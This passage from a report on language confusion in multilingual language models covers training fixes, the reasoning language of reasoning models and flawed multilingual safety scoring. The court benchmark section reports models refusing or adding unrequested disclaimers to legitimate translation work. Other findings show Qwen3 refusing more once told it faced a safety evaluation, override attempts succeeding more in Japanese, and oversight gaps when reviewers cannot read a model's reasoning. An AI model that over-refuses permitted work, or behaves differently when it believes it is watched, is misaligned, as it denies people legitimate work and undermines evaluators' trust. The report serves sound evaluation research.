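| ORPO | 97.27 | 55.12 | 69.75 | 54.61 |
| TLPO | 99.19 | 58.08 | 77.59 | 56.17 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by 7.6 points on average and by far more on some tasks. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics in English fell from 78.5% to 59.4%, although the tuning was meant only to keep replies in Chinese, Arabic, Korean or Japanese.

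### Penalising the wrong language with ORPO

Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token but does not explicitly penalize replies in the wrong language. Lee, Woo and colleagues suspected that this was why models mix languages in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025). They followed two small open model families, SmolLM2 and OLMo2, through their initial training and measured the probability the models gave to Korean-only and mixed-language replies. Both kinds of reply became more likely during training.

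Their remedy was odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt. One is the chosen reply, here in Korean, and the other is rejected, here in English. The training loss has two parts:

loss = fine-tuning loss on the chosen reply + β × [ − log ( *o*₁ ÷ (*o*₁ + *o*₂) ) ]

Here *o*₁ and *o*₂ are the odds the model gives to the chosen and the rejected reply. The odds are *P* ÷ (1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability averaged over the tokens of the reply. If the two replies have equal odds, the bracket equals log 2, or about 0.69. If the odds of the Korean reply are nine times those of the rejected reply, the bracket drops to about 0.11. Lee and colleagues set β, the weight of the penalty, to 0.1.

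The tuned models kept to Korean even at high temperatures. At a temperature of 1.2, 30.4% of the original OLMo2 7B's sentences were at least 90% Korean, compared with 98.8% after ORPO. At 0.7, the share rose from 93.8% to 99.9%. Lee and colleagues call this measure LPR, but it counts sentences and allows some foreign words, so it can't be compared with the benchmark's LPR. But supervised fine-tuning on the same Korean replies did nearly as well, so the penalty may have added little to these scores.

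Lee and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy from ORPO on a Korean multiple-choice test, but they did not run harder reasoning tests. Wider tests found losses. In tests by Choo and colleagues, ORPO lowered average accuracy by about three points and raised the pass rate by only 0.6 points when English was treated as neutral. In the Qwen team's comparison, ORPO matched their gate on Llama 3.1 8B but did much worse on Qwen3-8B. It also cut accuracy on the INCLUDE questions from 61.4% to 57.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.1% to 43.2% for Llama. ORPO's effect evidently depends on the model, and one test of general knowledge isn't enough to rule out damage.

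### Correcting single tokens with TLPO

ORPO lowers the probability of an entire rejected reply, even if only one word in two hundred is wrong. Token-Level Policy Optimization (TLPO), from Choo and colleagues, changes only the probabilities at the point where the error occurs.

The model first writes a reply to a training prompt. If the reply has no wrong-language word, training skips it. Otherwise the software finds the first confusion point and takes the 16 most likely tokens there. It lets the model write three more tokens after each candidate, because a single character can be split over several tokens, and then checks whether the result is in the wrong language. Each candidate receives a reward *R* according to that check. The software turns the rewards into an "advantage", which says how far to push each token up or down:

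*A*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ (*R*ᵢ − μ) ÷ *Z*

Here *p*ᵢ is the token's current probability, μ is the average reward weighted by probability, and *Z* scales the advantages so that their absolute values sum to 1.

Suppose the candidates for the next token in a Korean reply are two Korean tokens, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and a Ukrainian token with probability 0.3. Correct tokens earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The probability-weighted average reward, μ, is then 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625, and the advantages are +0.4, +0.1 and −0.5. The update lowers the Ukrainian token's probability and raises those of the Korean tokens in proportion to their existing values, so the model keeps its preference between them. It also limits how far any probability can move in one step and penalises drift from the original model.

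In a test with 100 prompts, training on the top eight candidate tokens also lowered the probability of wrong-language tokens ranked below them.

When English was treated as neutral, TLPO raised the pass rate about as much as supervised fine-tuning and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. When English counted as an error, TLPO had the highest average pass rate of any method, but more than a fifth of its replies still contained an English word and accuracy fell by two points. Under that rule, its pass rate on the benchmark's cross-lingual prompts was 57.3%, slightly below DPO's 58.3%. The four models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and the experiments ran on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, so a larger model would need considerably more computing power.

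Choo and colleagues warn that TLPO doesn't address safety, and that bias or toxic patterns in the original model may persist or grow stronger in the target language. The same warning applies to any method that makes a model write more in a language nobody has tested. When a model replies in the wrong language less often, the output-language half of a scope claim is easier to defend, but safety results from before the training were measured on a different model.

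### Reasoning models and the language of their reasoning

Some of what a reasoning model writes may be better left in another language. Developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer, whatever language the model reasoned in. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that a 7-billion-parameter version mixed languages steadily more in its reasoning as this training went on. Adding a reward for staying in one language prevented this increase. With that reward, mathematics scores were comparable and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the lower scores because people prefer readable output.

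If the reward lowers accuracy, the mixing may be useful. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the model mixed Chinese and English in 77.4% of its answers when the problems were in Chinese and in 0.6% when they were in English. In one typical switch, it used the English word "undefined" for division by zero. The word takes one token, while the Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous.

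The researchers then blocked every English token, so the model had to reason in Chinese. Accuracy on the Chinese MATH500 problems fell by 5.6 points, or about 28 problems. The same block improved accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance exam. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model being better at this material in Chinese, though it habitually switches to English when English is not blocked.

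They also trained a small network to predict whether a particular switch would help, and used it to force or forbid switches during generation. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the exam questions, though results varied a lot between runs. So some switches help and others hurt, at least in mathematics with these two languages. The researchers acknowledge that blocking tokens may itself lower accuracy, so the 5.6 points may overstate how much the mixing helps.

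Forcing a model to reason in the user's language can reduce accuracy more. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six open reasoning models on 370 questions in eleven languages. Asking a model to reason in a particular language often failed. Distilled-R1-32B, for example, almost always thought in English when told to think in French. The researchers then began the reasoning with a sentence in the requested language, such as the French for "By request, I will start thinking in French", and let the model continue. The table gives the averages for the two largest models, in percent.

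| Model and questions | Reasoning in the requested language, instruction only | With forced opening | Accuracy, instruction only | With forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled-R1-32B, competition mathematics | 46.3 | 97.9 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| Distilled-R1-32B, graduate-level science | 42.3 | 96.6 | 40.3 | 33.4 |
| Distilled-R1-32B, school mathematics | 94.0 | 98.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, competition mathematics | 32.9 | 95.8 | 44.8 | 29.6 |
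| Skywork-OR1-32B, graduate-level science | 32.8 | 94.7 | 53.6 | 39.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, school mathematics | 83.1 | 98.6 | 75.4 | 71.9 |

On competition mathematics, forcing the language reduced the number of correct answers by about a third for these two models and by roughly half for the four smaller models. On school mathematics, the difference was small. Further training on as few as 100 examples also made a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning match the requested language more closely, again with some loss of accuracy.

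*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found a smaller loss of accuracy for languages with plenty of training text. When models trained mainly on English reasoning had to reason in those languages, their scores usually changed by no more than one or two points. The method that enforced the language most reliably, with nearly 100% compliance, also gave the lowest accuracy of those tried. Enforcing the language may therefore reduce accuracy only a little on simple questions in Spanish, but a lot on hard questions in Telugu. These results all come from open models of 2025 or earlier, so anyone considering a current model would have to measure the loss again.

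### When the reviewer can't read the reasoning

Suppose a member asks the insurer's assistant whether her plan covers a drug. The model reasons in English, misreads an exclusion in the policy, and tells her in fluent Spanish that she is covered. A reviewer who reads only Spanish sees a clear, confident answer but can't read the English reasoning, which might have shown which clause the model misread.

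The loss is more serious for a safety review. When a model gives a harmful answer, its reasoning may show whether it took the request to be harmless or recognised the danger and answered anyway. These failures need different remedies, and reviewers often can't tell them apart from the reply alone. Qi and colleagues argue that users may find the reasoning useful for oversight only when it is in their own language. Readable reasoning is an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer, but it gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack.

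Machine translation can partly help reviewers who don't read the language a model reasons in, but it adds errors. A slight mistranslation can turn "the user may be a minor" into something vaguer. Mixed-language reasoning is even harder to review, because one reviewer would have to read both languages, and an automated monitor that searches for English phrases would miss the same idea in Chinese. For difficult tasks, it may still be better to let the model reason in its strongest language and hire reviewers who read that language. If the service shows the reasoning to users, the operator has to count it as output and keep it in one of the declared languages.

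### Comparing the methods

The table lists the methods roughly in order of cost. "Whoever runs the model" means a supplier or an operator with its own copy of the model.

| Method | What it assures | What it costs | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature or smaller nucleus | Fewer stray words; little change in replies wholly in the wrong language | Less varied text | Any operator whose supplier offers the setting |
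| Examples in the prompt | Nothing in general; can help or badly harm | Longer prompts, and tests for each kind of request | Any operator |
| Beam search | Fewer stray words; more cross-lingual line errors in Command R | Several times the computation | Whoever runs the model |
| Blocking every token outside one script | No text in other scripts; no control over languages that share a script | Names and technical terms; accuracy in some mathematics | Whoever runs the model |
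| Language Confusion Gate | Far fewer Chinese, Japanese or Latin characters in other scripts | Up to 12 hours of training on two GPUs; some legitimate foreign words | Whoever runs the model |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Most lines in the right language; stray words may increase | Training data, computation and possibly several points of accuracy | Whoever can train the model |
| ORPO | Strong results in Korean, weak ones in some other tests | Pairs of replies, computation and about three points of accuracy | Whoever can train the model |
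| TLPO | The best average pass rates of the four training methods | Eight H100 GPUs for small models; 0.3 to 2 points of accuracy | Whoever can train the model |
| Forcing the reasoning language | Readable reasoning in most cases | About a third to a half of correct answers on competition mathematics, less on the other question sets | Whoever can write the opening of the reasoning |

Of these methods, only blocking tokens by script can rule out some switches completely, but it can't keep English out of a Spanish reply because both languages use the Latin alphabet. The insurer, which buys its model from a supplier, can set a low temperature, name Spanish in the system prompt and write its examples in Spanish. These steps should lower the wrong-language rate, and the insurer could use the test matrix to measure by how much. To stop the remaining errors, it would have to check each reply before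 a member sees it.

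## Checking that wrong-language replies have not distorted the safety tests

None of these methods stops every wrong-language reply, so some will also appear in an operator's safety tests. Most automatic scoring is built for one language. The software may compare a reply with a reference answer, or search it for phrases such as "I can't help with that". If the reply is in another language, the software can record a refusal as an answer or a correct answer as a mistake. These errors can make the model look safer or less safe than it is.

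### Unlearning that appeared to work perfectly

Developers sometimes need to remove particular knowledge, such as a person's private details, from a trained model. This is called unlearning. It succeeds when the model can no longer answer questions about that person, so a lower score on those questions is better.

In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning in English alone works on a model that has learned the same facts in several languages. They invented 40 people with seven details each, such as birthday, job and religion, and wrote a question and answer about each detail in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean, for 1,400 pairs in total. They trained Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B on these pairs until the models could repeat nearly all the answers.

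The researchers then tried two methods of making the model forget a few of the people, using only the English pairs. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the correct answer less likely. Gradient difference does the same while continuing to train the model on the people it should remember.

The table gives the results for gradient difference. Exact match is the share of replies identical to the reference answer, which is always in the language of the question. The last two columns show the scores after an AI grader re-marked Qwen2's replies.

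| Question language | Llama 2, people to forget | Llama 2, people to keep | Qwen2, people to forget | Qwen2, people to keep | Qwen2 re-marked, to forget | Qwen2 re-marked, to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Korean | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Russian | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
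| Chinese | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

After unlearning, Qwen2 answered almost everything in Chinese, which made its exact-match scores misleading. It scored zero in four languages on the people it was supposed to forget, as if it had lost everything about them. But it also scored zero on the people it was supposed to remember, except in Chinese. When the researchers asked in German about the education of Melanie Ball, an invented person, it correctly replied in Chinese that she had finished high school. The reply scored zero because the reference answer was in German.

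To measure how much replies switched language, Hwang and colleagues split each one into overlapping fragments of three to six words and calculated the percentage that a language identification tool assigned to the wrong language. The percentage was 100% for English, German and Russian questions and 95.7% for Korean ones. For Llama 2 it averaged 0.27%, so exact match worked on that model.

Their explanation is that gradient ascent penalises the English words of an answer, and a model with strong links between languages can avoid the penalty by giving the same answer in Chinese. Llama 2 learned mostly from English text, so it can't do this. As they expected, Llama 3.1 8B, a more multilingual model, answered English questions in Spanish. Asked where one invented person was born, it correctly replied "Mexico" in a Spanish sentence. Asked about her job, it replied in Spanish that she was an accountant,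 but the correct answer was pilot. Both replies score zero on exact match, so that metric can't distinguish a fact the model kept from one it lost.

The researchers propose scoring replies by their meaning. They gave GPT-4o mini each reply along with the required information and told it to accept that information in any language. They first checked that it could recognise sentences with the same meaning across languages, and that its scores for Llama 2 showed the same pattern as exact match. By this measure, Qwen2 still correctly answered half the questions about people it should have forgotten and 92% of the others.

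The half is a rough figure. The forget scores are all consistent with a set of 14 questions per language, seven about each of two people, so one answer moves a score by seven points. Some correct answers may also be lucky guesses, because gender, religion and education have only two or three possible answers each. A model guessing from the researchers' lists would get about one question in five right. The study is good evidence that the zeros were false, but weak evidence of how much Qwen2 remembered.

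Unlearning in all five languages almost eliminated the switching. A developer can only do that if it knows which languages the model learned the facts in, and Hwang and colleagues point out that developers usually don't.

### A Hindi sentence and a false hallucination rate

When a test counts a match with the reference in a model's favor, replies in the wrong language make the model look worse. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* gave five small open models 500 English questions from each of two sets, under eight conditions, for 40,000 evaluations in total. In one condition, the model saw only the question. In six, the question followed a note in Spanish, Hindi or Chinese, given once or three times in a row, with an instruction to ignore it. In the last, the question followed an unrelated English paragraph from Wikipedia.

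One of the sets, TriviaQA, consists of trivia questions with short answers. The researchers counted a reply as a hallucination if it matched none of the accepted answers and contained no phrase such as "I don't know". For Llama 3.1 8B, the hallucination rate was 0.416 on plain questions and 0.710 after a single Hindi sentence.

More than half of the second set of replies, 291 out of 500, contained Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The researchers read all 291. In 148 cases the model had answered the same question correctly without the Hindi sentence, and in 120 of those the new answer was still right but written in Devanagari, such as "Colombia" spelled in Hindi letters. The automatic score had counted these 120 among its 355 hallucinations, a rate of 0.710. Removing them leaves 235, or 0.470. The Hindi sentence therefore raised the hallucination rate by 5.4 percentage points, not the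 29.4 that the automatic score showed.

Even 0.470 may be slightly too high. The correction doesn't credit the model for any question it got wrong at first and then answered correctly in Hindi. The software also checked for "I don't know" by searching for English phrases, so it would have counted a Hindi "I don't know" as a hallucination.

The other four models used Devanagari in at most 1.2% of their replies, but three of them said "I don't know" much more often after the Hindi sentence. Qwen 2.5 3B did so on 35.2% of the plain questions and on 73.0% after the Hindi sentence. Its hallucination rate fell by 25 points, which looks like an improvement, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 12 points. An evaluator who looked only at the hallucination rate would have overestimated the harm to Llama's answers and missed the harm to Qwen's.

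The second set, TruthfulQA, was multiple choice. The software took the model's answer from the probabilities of the letters A to D, so the model couldn't switch languages. Llama 3.1 8B, which had switched so often on the trivia questions, showed no significant drop in accuracy. A multiple-choice safety test can therefore show no problem even when the model often replies to users in the wrong language.

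All five models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The scoring problem can affect a model of any age, however, because exact-match scoring marks any correct answer in an unexpected script as wrong.

### Refusal detectors that search for phrases

Many safety tests count how often a model refuses harmful requests, and the simplest detectors look for set phrases. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) used a detector that looked for "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able", and also treated any reply under 50 characters as a refusal. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. But 20 of the 58 refusals used a curly apostrophe in "can't", which the original search pattern didn't match. Without a fix, the ratio would have been 1.15, hiding most of the difference between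 the two groups.

A detector that can miss a third of one group's refusals because of an apostrophe will miss nearly all refusals in another language. On harmful requests, each missed refusal counts as help, which makes the model look less safe. The length rule can have the opposite effect, because a complete Chinese sentence often takes fewer than 50 characters, so a short harmful answer in Chinese could count as a refusal.

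Translating the phrase list only partly solves this. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) compared rules written for Chinese refusals with a classifier trained on labelled examples. The rules detected refusals in 24.5% of replies and the classifier in 29.5%. The researchers checked 100 replies that only the classifier had flagged and found that 98 were real refusals. So the rules seem to have missed about one refusal in six, even though they were written for Chinese.

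### How reliable AI graders are in each language

An AI grader is the obvious replacement for a phrase list because it can read many languages, but its error rate varies by language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of two open models in ten languages by government AI safety bodies from eight countries and the European Union. The AI grader disagreed with human annotators 18.9% of the time for Japanese, 15.0% for Telugu, 10.6% for Mandarin, 8.9% for Farsi, 8.3% for French, 6.7% for Korean, and 5% or less for each of the other four languages, including English. When they disagreed, it was most often because the grader had accepted a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful details.

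The grader also missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the reply. Refusals in Farsi often begin with an explanation, perhaps because a direct "no" would seem impolite.

These percentages are grouped by the language of the prompt, but the replies were often in another language. One model answered 50% of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin. One of the two models answered 35% of the Farsi prompts in English. The grader's 8.9% error rate for Farsi therefore includes many English replies, which were probably easier to grade, so its error rate on replies written in Farsi may be higher.

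Agreement between two AI graders doesn't show that either is right. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested how four models responded to harmful and harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. Two AI graders labelled a sample of the replies as refusals or not, and their agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In Telugu, kappa between the two graders was 0.88. It was only 0.56 between the main grader and a native speaker who reviewed its labels, and in all 68 disagreements the grader had labelled as a refusal a reply that the native speaker judged to be compliant. Four prompts accounted for 46 of these disagreements, so the problem may be narrower than the overall figure suggests. But the reviewers could see the grader's labels, which may have made them more likely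 to agree with it.

Refusals are among the easier things for AI to grade. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders agreed fairly well across languages about explicit signals such as refusal, especially for requests about violence, and much less about qualities such as cultural sensitivity. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models as graders on a wider range of tasks in 25 languages and measured how consistent their judgements were across languages. The average kappa was about 0.3, and larger models were not reliably better.

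### A procedure for logging and re-scoring replies

An operator can find most of these problems by treating the language of each reply as a test result in its own right.

1. **Log the language of every reply.** Keep the full text and record whether each reply is in the expected language, in another language or mixed. In the joint government test of AI agents, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, had annotators record this for every task.
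2. **Report results by the language received.** Garg and colleagues logged that Qwen2.5-72B answered 10.2% of harmful Hindi requests in another language. Averaged over their five test conditions, it refused about 82% of these requests. Depending on how many of the other-language replies were refusals, its refusal rate in Hindi itself could have been anywhere from 80% to 91%.
3. **Re-score the mismatches.** Someone who reads the language can do this by hand. An AI grader can do it if native speakers have first checked its labels in that language, on many different prompts and without seeing the labels. They should also check a sample of replies in the expected language, since the scoring can be wrong there too.
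4. **State how many replies were left out, and why.** Garg and colleagues excluded none for being in the wrong language, and give the number of replies left in each group after removing unusable ones. Seah and colleagues left unassessable cases out of the total when they calculated how often graders and humans disagreed, but their formula for the pass rate divides by all tasks. Readers need to know which total each percentage uses.

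The test should also include some questions the model ought to answer correctly. Qwen2 scored zero on questions about the people it was meant to remember, which was the clearest sign that the scoring had failed. Vij and colleagues suggest telling the model beforehand which language to use. This should reduce mismatches, but the results then apply only to services that give the same instruction.

Suppose the insurer sends its Spanish-language assistant 300 requests in Spanish for other members' medical records. The assistant should refuse them all. A detector searches the replies for Spanish refusal phrases, and then a bilingual employee reads every reply. The numbers in the table are invented.

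| Language of the reply | Replies | Refusals found by the detector | Refusals found by the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 270 | 240 | 246 |
| English | 24 | 0 | 15 |
| Mixed | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 300 | 243 (81.0%) | 265 (88.3%) |

The detector's refusal rate of 81.0% is too low, mainly because it missed every English refusal. If the insurer dropped the English and mixed replies, it would report 91.1%, the reader's figure for Spanish alone. That figure is accurate for Spanish, but it leaves out the nine English replies in which the assistant did not refuse. English replies make up 8% of all replies but about a quarter of the failures to refuse.

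However, the insurer can't conclude much about English from 24 replies. The reader found refusals in 62.5% of them, but with so few replies the true rate could plausibly be between 43% and 79%. To find out how the assistant behaves in English, the insurer would have to ask for English replies on purpose and test enough of them.

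## Checking whether safety results hold in another output language

In the insurer's invented test, the assistant refused about nine in ten improper requests when it replied in Spanish and about six in ten when it replied in English. Most published multilingual safety tests can't show whether such gaps are normal, because they change the prompt language and the output language at the same time. A researcher typically translates a set of harmful requests from English into, say, Bengali, sends both versions to a model and compares how often it refuses. Because the Bengali requests usually get Bengali replies, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output language.

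If the model refuses less often in Bengali, it may have failed to recognise the translated requests as harmful, or it may have recognised them but be less reliable at refusing when it writes Bengali. The difference hardly matters for a service whose users always get replies in their own language, but it matters a great deal for language confusion, because tests conducted entirely in Spanish or entirely in English don't cover a Spanish request that gets an English reply.

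### A court that translates descriptions of crimes

The best evidence that separates the two comes from Switzerland. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Criminal rulings describe violence and sexual offences in detail, and the models sometimes refuse to process them or add unrequested warnings. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure how often this happens.

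The researchers started with more than 15,000 public criminal rulings and used a list of obscene, sexual and violent words to find 648 long passages. Three AI judges compared these passages in pairs, and the researchers kept the 100 most severe. They chose passages by content, not by whether models had refused them, so the set doesn't favour any model. Of the 100 originals, 71 were in German and 29 in French. Another model, Grok 4.3, translated them so that each was available in German, French, Italian and English, which gave 400 passages in total.

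Each prompt has a source language (that of the passage), an instruction language and an output language. The instruction is always in either the source or the output language, since a clerk is unlikely to write in Italian to request a French version of a German passage. A German passage therefore yields six translation prompts, with three possible output languages and two possible instruction languages for each. It yields seven summary prompts, because a summary can also be in German. Thirteen prompts for each of 400 passages make 5,200. The researchers ran each prompt three times at a temperature of 0.7, for 15,600 replies per model.

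Three AI judges then decided by majority vote whether each reply refused the task and whether it added a disclaimer about the content. They agreed almost perfectly on refusals (kappa about 0.98) and fairly well on disclaimers (0.75 to 0.80). The table gives the translation results in percent. It leaves out combinations where the model almost never showed the behaviour, including all those with Qwen3 32B, which neither refused nor added disclaimers.

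| Model | Behaviour | German output | French output | Italian output | English output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Refusal | 1.9 | 13.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Refusal | 6.6 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Disclaimer | 11.7 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 12.8 |
| Apertus 70B | Disclaimer | 3.9 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Disclaimer | 21.4 | 23.4 | 20.2 | 41.2 |

Llama refused seven times as often when the output was French as when it was German, and Gemma added disclaimers to English translations about twice as often as to translations into other languages. The models were not all most cautious in the same language. GPT-OSS refused least in English and most in Italian, but all three models that added disclaimers added the fewest in Italian. Wuhrmann and colleagues think developers applied safety training unevenly across languages. That explanation fits the pattern, but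 the researchers had no training data to check it against.

Results also depended on the task. GPT-OSS refused 14.7% of summary requests and 7.0% of translation requests, while Gemma added disclaimers to 8.2% of summaries and 26.5% of translations. A result for one task in French therefore doesn't reliably predict the result for another task, even in French.

The averages in the table don't fully isolate the effect of output language, because half the requests for French output also had French instructions. The researchers publish separate averages by source, instruction and output language, which allow a rough check. When the instruction was in a language other than the output language, Llama's refusal rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14% for French output, but at most 3.8% for German. So the output language probably matters for Llama, but these averages don't show how much of the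 gap would remain if only the output language changed.

Translation requests isolate the effect of the instruction's language. A clerk who wants a German passage translated into French can ask in German or in French, and the passage and the output language stay the same. Asking in the language of the passage rather than the output language multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. If a model refused 5% of requests written in the output language, those ratios would raise the rate to about 8% and 12%. Disclaimers also became more common, except from Apertus. The researchers call this their cleanest result, and it means that a test of output language has to keep the instruction's language constant.

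Chance also had a large effect on the results. Pooled over the five models, 81.1% of prompts never produced a refusal or a disclaimer in three runs, 8.2% did so once, 4.7% twice and 6.0% every time. A tester who ran each prompt once would have flagged about 12% of them, although 19% produced a refusal or disclaimer at least once in three runs. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute 27% of the variation to chance and recommend at least three runs per prompt.

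Three of the four versions of every passage are machine translations, and an act described bluntly in a German ruling may sound milder or harsher in Grok's French translation. This could create differences between source languages, but it matters less when comparing outputs from the same passage. Nobody checked the AI judges against human experts. The passages are also the most severe ones available, so the rates don't describe the court's routine work.

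The main limit for a safety argument is that the benchmark measures over-caution. The clerks' requests are legitimate, so every refusal is an error. Llama's higher refusal rate in French doesn't show that it would refuse requests for help with a crime more often in French. It could be worse in French at telling legitimate requests from criminal ones.

### Tests in which both languages change

For harmful requests, the evidence comes mostly from tests that translate the prompt but don't specify the output language. Vij and colleagues describe a joint test by national AI institutes in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to get a model to break its rules. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, but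 the results are not matched to named models. Human annotators judged a reply acceptable if it was relevant and would not help someone planning harm.

On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10 to 15 points. They were weakest against attempts to override the model's rules. In the Japanese team's tests, such attempts succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English on one model, and 33% in Japanese and 23% in English on the other. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a category, so one model's result would have been a poor estimate of the other's.

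English was not always the safest language. On privacy, its acceptability rate was about 8 points lower than that of the best-scoring language for one model and 14 points lower for the other.

These results, like the grading errors from the same exercise, are grouped by prompt language, although many replies were in another language. On one set of Japanese prompts, 62% of the outputs were in English. The Kenyan team describes a Kiswahili prompt that got an English reply, while the same prompt in English got a clearer refusal with legal reasons. Both replies were in English, so the prompt language may have made the difference. But the exercise used only one run per language, so the difference could also be chance. The tests also date from around February 2025, and most languages had few annotators.

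*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) examines how often a model's behaviour changes when only the language of the prompt changes. Researchers wrote 500 English prompts on subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health, including 125 harmless ones, and native speakers translated them into twelve South Asian languages. Ten models answered, and GPT-4o labelled each reply safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A model's replies to the same prompt got the same label across all the languages only 12.8% of the time.

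That figure comes from a very strict test, which counts a single different label among twelve as disagreement. On a looser measure of consistency, the models scored between 58.0% (Mistral 7B) and 84.8% (Grok-3). Even if each label had an independent 85% chance of matching, all twelve would match only about 14% of the time (0.85¹²).

Labelling errors make exact agreement rarer still. In a check of 400 replies, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that GPT-4o's labels missed harm in 8.25% and wrongly reported it in 3.8%, about 12% in all. If those errors were independent, a model that behaved identically in every language would receive twelve matching labels only about a fifth of the time. The guidelines also let a clear refusal count as "safe", so a change from "safe" to "refusal" may involve no change in behaviour.

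The differences between models are more reliable than the 12.8% figure. GPT-4o labelled 1% of Grok-3's replies unsafe, 5% of Llama 4's, and nearly half of those from Qwen 1.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Replies in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi were more often ambiguous or refusals than those in Hindi and Marathi. The limit of 200 tokens per reply may explain part of this, because text in Indian scripts often takes more tokens and an answer that stops halfway can look ambiguous.

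Garg and colleagues give more recent refusal rates for Indian languages, for both harmful and harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of requests refused when the prompt opened with only a line calling the model a helpful assistant. It omits Bengali for brevity and Telugu because the grader was unreliable in that language.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Hindi | Harmful, Tamil | Harmful, Kannada | Harmless, English | Harmless, Kannada |
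|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9 | 79.9 | 74.9 | 93.0 | 1.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.9 | 76.4 | 64.8 | 63.8 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.9 | 78.9 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 2.5 | 11.1 |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 77.9 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

Testing only in English would have underestimated Gemma's refusal rate in Kannada by 21 points and overestimated Qwen3's by 17. Gemma also refused one in seven harmless Kannada requests, so its high refusal rate isn't entirely an improvement. Qwen2.5 refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones than in English, though token limits cut off more than a tenth of its harmful replies in Tamil and Kannada. Sarvam-M, a model trained further for Indian languages, had the most even results.

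When Garg and colleagues told Qwen3 that it was taking part in a formal safety evaluation, its refusal rate rose from 63.8% to 88.9% in Kannada and from 80.9% to 91.5% in English. The gap between the languages shrank from 17 points to under 3. An openly announced safety test could therefore make results appear to carry over to another language when they wouldn't in ordinary use.

Behaviour other than refusal can also vary between languages. Anthropic compared the values Claude expresses in the 20 languages most used on its chat service. According to The Decoder, it used 309,815 anonymised conversations from two weeks in May 2026. Replies in Arabic were warmer, and replies in Dutch were franker about shortcomings. In an example from Anthropic, reported in The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, two people ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian,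 and get assessments with different emphases.

These differences can matter for safety, since someone asking about a risky investment could be worse off with the warmer reply. But they are modest, and their cause is unclear. The study's four scales, such as warmth against rigour, capture about 15% of the variation left after controlling for the task, the topic and the user's own values. A Claude model assigned the value labels, and some languages had far more data than others. People writing in Arabic and in Dutch also chose their own questions, so the study isn't a controlled comparison of output languages.

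### Evidence that safety does carry over

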